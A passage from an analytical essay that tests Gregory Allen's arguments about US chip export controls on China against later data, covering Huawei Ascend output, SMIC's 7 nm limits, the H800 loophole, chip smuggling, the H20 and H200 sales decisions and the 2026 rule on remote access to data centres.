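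Memory was the tighter limit, and SemiAnalysis expected it to reduce production sharply in 2026. It forecast that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei would not reach a million chips without more foreign memory. But Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, which matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

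Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM will supply 240,000 chips, so SemiAnalysis was about right. But Huawei got around the shortage with the new Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of the 1.5 million chips and probably uses slower memory of the kind found in phones. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models. Most of the other half are 910Cs that use up the foreign stockpile.

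Huawei also made the dies smaller. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with two of about 666 in the 910C. The smaller dies give the 950 weaker specifications, which McGuire took as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make good chips in China. They also make the chip much easier to produce. If SMIC's defect rate stayed the same, the yield would rise from 20 to about 38 percent, and each wafer would give about 54 good dies instead of 16. SMIC makes the 950 with a newer process that may have more defects, so the gain could be smaller.

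Allen predicted in March 2025 that China would have "millions" of Ascends within a year or two. Adding SemiAnalysis's figure for 2024 to Epoch AI's for 2025 and 2026 gives about 2.8 million by the end of 2026. He was barely right about the total, but Huawei was not yet making millions a year. Epoch AI calculates that the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 have the raw processing power of only 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei is producing less than 4 percent as much computing power.

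This partly supports Allen's warning. Huawei became a large producer despite controls on its factories and memory. But Allen worried that China would build data centres that could compete with American ones, and on these figures Huawei alone is nowhere near supplying enough chips for them. His January 2025 view that Huawei would be unable to meet China's own demand has held up better than the more alarmed view in his March report.

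Most of Allen's Huawei figures came from unnamed sources, and some are better supported than others. The teardown and SemiAnalysis's count support what he wrote about TSMC's dies. The later growth in SMIC's capacity is consistent with his account of the tool transfers but does not prove it. The 20 percent yield is the weakest of his main numbers. It came from one source, although other industry sources rejected the Financial Times' higher figure.

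### Still near 7 nm

Allen expected SMIC to stay at 7 nm, "or perhaps a flawed 5 nm technology node", for many years. In December 2025 he told the Senate, more cautiously, that SMIC might remain stuck for more years. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times to draw finer features, which is slower and creates more chances for error.

SMIC has improved only slightly since then. In April 2025 the market research firm TrendForce (2025) relayed a Taiwanese press report that SMIC's next process, N+3, had a transistor density similar to that of TSMC's 6 nm process, but probably low yields. N+3 is now in mass production. Epoch AI still classes it as a 7 nm process and puts its density at half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. N+3's successor, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser. The teardown of the 910C doesn't show how much SMIC has improved,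 because TSMC made the dies.

A Chinese EUV machine would change this, and Allen took Huawei's work on one seriously. He described research sites in Shanghai and Shenzhen staffed partly by veterans of foreign chip and equipment companies, and thought the sites were very likely benefiting from state-backed espionage. Even so, he saw no credible way for China to get EUV soon. In December 2025, TechCentral and other outlets reported a Chinese prototype. That is earlier than Allen's 2023 guess of a decade or more suggested, but a prototype is far from a machine that can run reliably in a factory. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

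Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking layers of transistors, though the first Ascend to use this method is not due until 2030. In the meantime it is releasing new chips faster. In September 2026 it announced the Ascend 960 for 2027, which will still trail Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, a prospect that Allen had dismissed in January 2025. But the company admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), so large exports would leave fewer chips for Chinese customers.

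## What export controls can achieve, and the H20 decision

In CSIS's March 2025 report, Allen wrote that export controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". The United States had to prevent large-scale smuggling of AI chips and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, and he thought both would be extremely difficult. If Washington did everything right, he expected it to gain a meaningful edge, "though far from permanent".

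Allen thought the worst policy was "to regulate aggressively but with large loopholes and weak enforcement". He had already complained in 2023 that this combination brought the drawbacks of strict controls without all the benefits. He thought it described policy under the first Trump administration and much of the Biden administration, so he blamed DeepSeek's success partly on how Washington had carried out the controls. This defence of export controls can excuse any failure, so it is convincing only if the loopholes were real and large enough to explain DeepSeek's success.

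### The H800 loophole

The largest loophole was in the October 2022 rule, which allowed fast processors to be exported to China if their interconnect was slow. Government sources told Allen that officials had expected Nvidia to need several years to design a new chip for China, leaving Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. But Nvidia builds its chips so that it can disable faulty parts after manufacturing, and it used this feature to make the A800, an A100 with a slower interconnect and the same processing power. The H800, made from the more powerful H100, needed only minor redesign.

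Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS didn't fix it until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly that period, although this includes some chips that few people use for AI. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, so Allen saw its success as largely a delayed effect of the 2022 flaw, a view the dates support.

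Allen is less consistent about how good the H800 was. He cites reporting by The Information that it was so close to the H100 that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling. He also cites an estimate by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributes this to their use of H800s. But a company that needed four times as many chips would have had a strong reason to smuggle. If the H800 was nearly as good as the H100, the loophole explains DeepSeek's success, but then Liang's estimate is poor evidence that the controls were working.

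### DeepSeek's chips, smuggling and enforcement

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies owned that many. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that in early 2025 the two companies held at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. Only the H100 had never been legal to sell in China, so if these figures are right, five-sixths of the chips were models that Nvidia had at some point been allowed to sell there.

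Allen thought DeepSeek had probably told the truth about using H800s, because many of its methods are designed for chips with slow interconnects. But it would have had to hide any H100s it had, and some Chinese media reported that it used them to train R1.

By early 2024, with the H800 banned, Allen's industry sources were describing large-scale smuggling of H100s. The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At the $25,000 to $60,000 per chip that Allen later quoted to the Senate, the combined total of at least $800 million would buy between 13,000 and 32,000 chips. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China legally in 2024. The smuggling estimate covers only the networks that journalists found, and an H100 is much more powerful than an H20, but the legal sales probably mattered more than the smuggling.

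Enforcement was still badly understaffed and underfunded. BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to oversee American exports to every restricted country of goods with military uses, and chips were one category among hundreds. Allen wanted more money, more agents and more help from the intelligence agencies, which had supported this work during the Cold War. Instead, in February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded a unit that investigated corporate export violations. The Wire China reported later that year that BIS had lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff, although a proposed budget would raise its funding by 59 percent.

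### Did the controls help DeepSeek?

Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that the controls had backfired. In her view, China's efficiency gains were a direct response to the restrictions, and the US had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". Allen accepted that DeepSeek had concentrated on methods suited to the H800 because that was the best option it had, but he gave three reasons for rejecting the claim that the controls had backfired.

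His first was that every leading AI company was already trying to become more efficient, since there was a lot of money in it. High-Flyer had been obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed, so the controls didn't create the goal, but they could still have made DeepSeek pursue it harder. DeepSeek's programming below the level of CUDA was hard work, and a company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do it. Zhang is probably right about some of DeepSeek's methods, even if the trend toward efficiency would have continued without the controls.

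Second, Allen asked how far ahead China might be if the controls had never existed. Before 2022 Chinese companies were producing more AI patents than American companies and nearly as many highly cited papers, and were spending nearly as much on data centres. He concluded that without controls China might already be in the lead. Nobody can test this claim, and his account of the H800 makes it harder to believe. If the 2022 rule barely restricted Chinese companies until October 2023, effective chip controls had existed for only 15 months when R1 came out, and Nvidia was selling H20s for most of that time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT within weeks of the first rule, too soon for the rule to have played any part in it.

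The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that the controls were slowing China down. Besides Liang's complaint about chip bans, Allen quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the company's "most severe problem". Wang expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term.

Allen's third reply was that each chip sold to China was one that another buyer, usually an American company, could not get. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the world market for AI chips and could sell every one that TSMC made for it. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to take more of their money.

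This is the best of the three replies, because it depends on a shortage that anyone could see. It holds only while the shortage lasts, and it applies less to chips that Nvidia has already built for China. But it doesn't answer Zhang, because the controls could have given American companies more chips and still pushed Chinese companies to use theirs better.

### The H20 decision

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in August 2025, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND explained that the chip has about a seventh of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which the rules for AI chips did not limit. That makes it mediocre for training but very good for inference. Reasoning models like R1 made the H20 more valuable because they generate a lot of text before answering.

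The Trump administration changed its mind about the H20 twice in 2025. In early April, the press reported that the chip would be exempt from controls, according to the show notes for CSIS's *Tariffs, Nvidia's H20 Export Control Exemption, and OMB's New AI Guidance*. Later that month the government required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July the administration decided to allow sales again, and more than 20 national security experts and former officials, including some who served under Trump, asked it to reconsider.

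On 11 August Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, though he had asked for 20 percent. Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips even though Washington was now willing to allow the sales. By the end of the month Nvidia had halted H20 production for China, according to the show notes in the CSIS podcast feed, and the notes for 24 September refer to a reported Chinese ban on Nvidia's chips.

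Allen argued against the sales on the podcast of 7 August. The show notes don't give his arguments, but Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* quotes him. He said that "all the best Chinese AI companies say: buying H20s would help", and that if the United States was in a race, it should think carefully before helping the other side. He compared the sales to supplying computers to the Soviet space programme, which American law had forbidden.

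He also argued that controls had been good for Nvidia. Before the United States restricted any of Nvidia's chips, Beijing had ordered a three-year programme to replace foreign technology, and Huawei was ready to benefit. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Allen said Huawei would otherwise be a "much more significant threat to Nvidia".

The history is plausible, though Allen told the Senate that the order covered government agencies and many state-owned enterprises, while the big buyers of H20s were private companies like Tencent. The larger problem is that the controls that held Huawei back were on its manufacturing. Washington could keep all of them and still allow H20 sales, so this argument gives no reason to block those sales. His point about what Chinese companies want is much more relevant.

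### The case for selling

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, made the opposite case in July in *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership*. He argued that blocking a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules sent companies the wrong signal. He also argued that blocking it risked giving Huawei the market and pushing Chinese developers away from American technology, and that Nvidia would lose money it could spend on research. Nvidia told The Wire China that the Biden-era controls had "enriched Huawei" without any benefit.

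The administration said that the H20 was obsolete and that Huawei already had something similar. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. One official pointed out that the new policy was still stricter than the Biden administration's, which had never required a licence for the H20.

Heim disagreed that the H20 was obsolete, since no Chinese chip had memory as fast. He thought the number of chips mattered even more. Nvidia might sell a million H20s a year, five times the government's estimate of Huawei's output. That estimate was probably far too low, but a million H20s would still have added a great deal to China's supply.

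The argument about research money is weaker than it sounds, because Nvidia doesn't need the Chinese market to pay for its research, at least while demand is high enough for it to sell everything it makes. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of the total fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew even faster.

The argument that chip sales keep China dependent on the US is more serious, since a Chinese lab that stays with Nvidia's CUDA software isn't helping Huawei fix its alternative, CANN. But American influence over a dependent China would come from the threat to cut off supply, and buyers who take that threat seriously will prepare for it. Heim said Chinese cloud companies were already buying Huawei's Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's because they didn't know when Washington would cut them off again. The policy changes between April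 and August can only have encouraged them.

### China turns the chip down

Both sides can cite Beijing's refusal as evidence. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank affiliated with Castro's center, argued that the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted", a home market without Nvidia. Allen could answer that if Beijing rejects the chips when they are offered, it was never going to let Chinese companies depend on them.

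Allen has the stronger argument, because a strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips works only if China is willing to buy them. But Beijing's refusal also makes the American decision less important than he suggested. The refusal doesn't contradict his claim that the H20 would help Chinese AI companies. They need computing power now, but Beijing is prepared to let them go without enough of it for the sake of a domestic chip industry. Beijing may also have been holding out for a better chip, which Trump offered in December.

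### The Senate testimony

Allen's testimony of 2 December 2025 is his fullest answer to the claim that controls only speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. He repeated his 2024 point about solar cells and added the example of electric cars, another industry without American export controls. Tesla began a major manufacturing push in China in late 2018 and built up a network of local suppliers, which provided more than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory by 2024. Those suppliers now also serve Tesla's Chinese competitors, which have reportedly hired most of Tesla's early Chinese employees.

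Like the solar example, this can't show that controls have no effect on China's efforts, and Allen didn't claim that. He concluded that it is wrong to say controls always speed up Chinese self-sufficiency or that exports always slow it, though few critics would say "always".

Tesla is also an awkward comparison for Nvidia. Tesla moved production to China and trained its suppliers, while Nvidia sells finished chips made in Taiwan. The lesson applies much better to makers of chipmaking equipment. Before October 2022, they helped Chinese customers plan factories, install machines and solve production problems. According to Allen's sources, some also did research on advanced manufacturing for these customers.

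He then asked the senators to imagine the United States selling nuclear submarines to China without limits. By the critics' logic, the sales would fund American research and discourage China from building its own submarines. But Allen said China would buy the submarines, copy them as fast as it could and keep supporting its own shipyards.

Allen called this an "admittedly extreme" example, and it is persuasive mostly because a submarine is a weapon. Nobody would sell one to a rival, even if the sale delayed the rival's own programme. The example also depends on the buyer being able to learn to make the product by taking it apart. Huawei already knows how to design AI chips. It lacks a factory that can make them well, and it won't learn how to build one from an H20. Submarines have no equivalent of CUDA, so the example leaves out the best argument for selling. Like the Tesla comparison, it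 works better for chipmaking tools, which Chinese companies buy and copy.

Allen gave a more balanced account of the chip controls' record, telling the senators that they had "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies, at different times and in different ways. He said they had reversed Chinese progress in flash memory and smartphone chips, perhaps only temporarily, but had also frightened companies into replacing American suppliers. The memory maker YMTC began such a campaign in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time, before any significant controls applied to it. Allen rightly argued that wanting to be self-sufficient is different from getting there faster, but YMTC was already putting substantial effort into getting there.

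Allen ranked the controls on advanced chipmaking equipment as the most important. He thought that without the ban on EUV machines, one of which SMIC had reportedly ordered in April 2018, Chinese chipmakers might by now be level with the world's best. He also didn't think the controls had cost equipment makers much business overall. China bought fewer advanced tools but more of the older kinds, while the advanced tools went to factories in other countries. ASML's finance chief had told investors that the company bases its sales forecasts on global demand for wafers, and that it doesn't matter to ASML where its customers make them.

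The evidence supports this ranking better than it supports his case against the H20. A chip adds to China's computing power once, while a chipmaking tool produces chips for years. China has also found advanced tools very hard to replace.

### The H200 and remote access

Six days after the testimony, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Allen opposed this. The show notes for 9 December refer to "Greg's case against the move" but don't give his reasons.

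Others disagreed about how much the chip mattered. ITIF noted that Nvidia had released the Hopper design in 2022 and since replaced it with the much faster Blackwell, so China would get good American chips but not the best. Chris McGuire was more concerned about quantity, and calculated in his CFR article that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

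BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on 13 January 2026. It reviews each application individually, and the chips must pass through the United States for inspection and a 25 percent import duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The rule also caps sales to China at half of sales to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that this cap would allow about 890,000 chips, less than a third of McGuire's figure but still enough to strengthen Chinese AI considerably.

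Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that Beijing blocked H200 imports in January and that deliveries were still negligible in July. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August under Chinese import licences. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

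Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. At $25,000 each, that is at most 96,000 chips, about a ninth of what IAPS thought the rule would allow. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

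Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls through data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, which is a tiny cluster by a leading lab's standards.

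Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion rule.

This closes a large loophole of the kind Allen had complained about. But the new licence requirement for data centres depends on what exporters know about the centres' customers, which BIS will have to check. The old tool controls similarly depended on what SiEn and Pensun told their suppliers.
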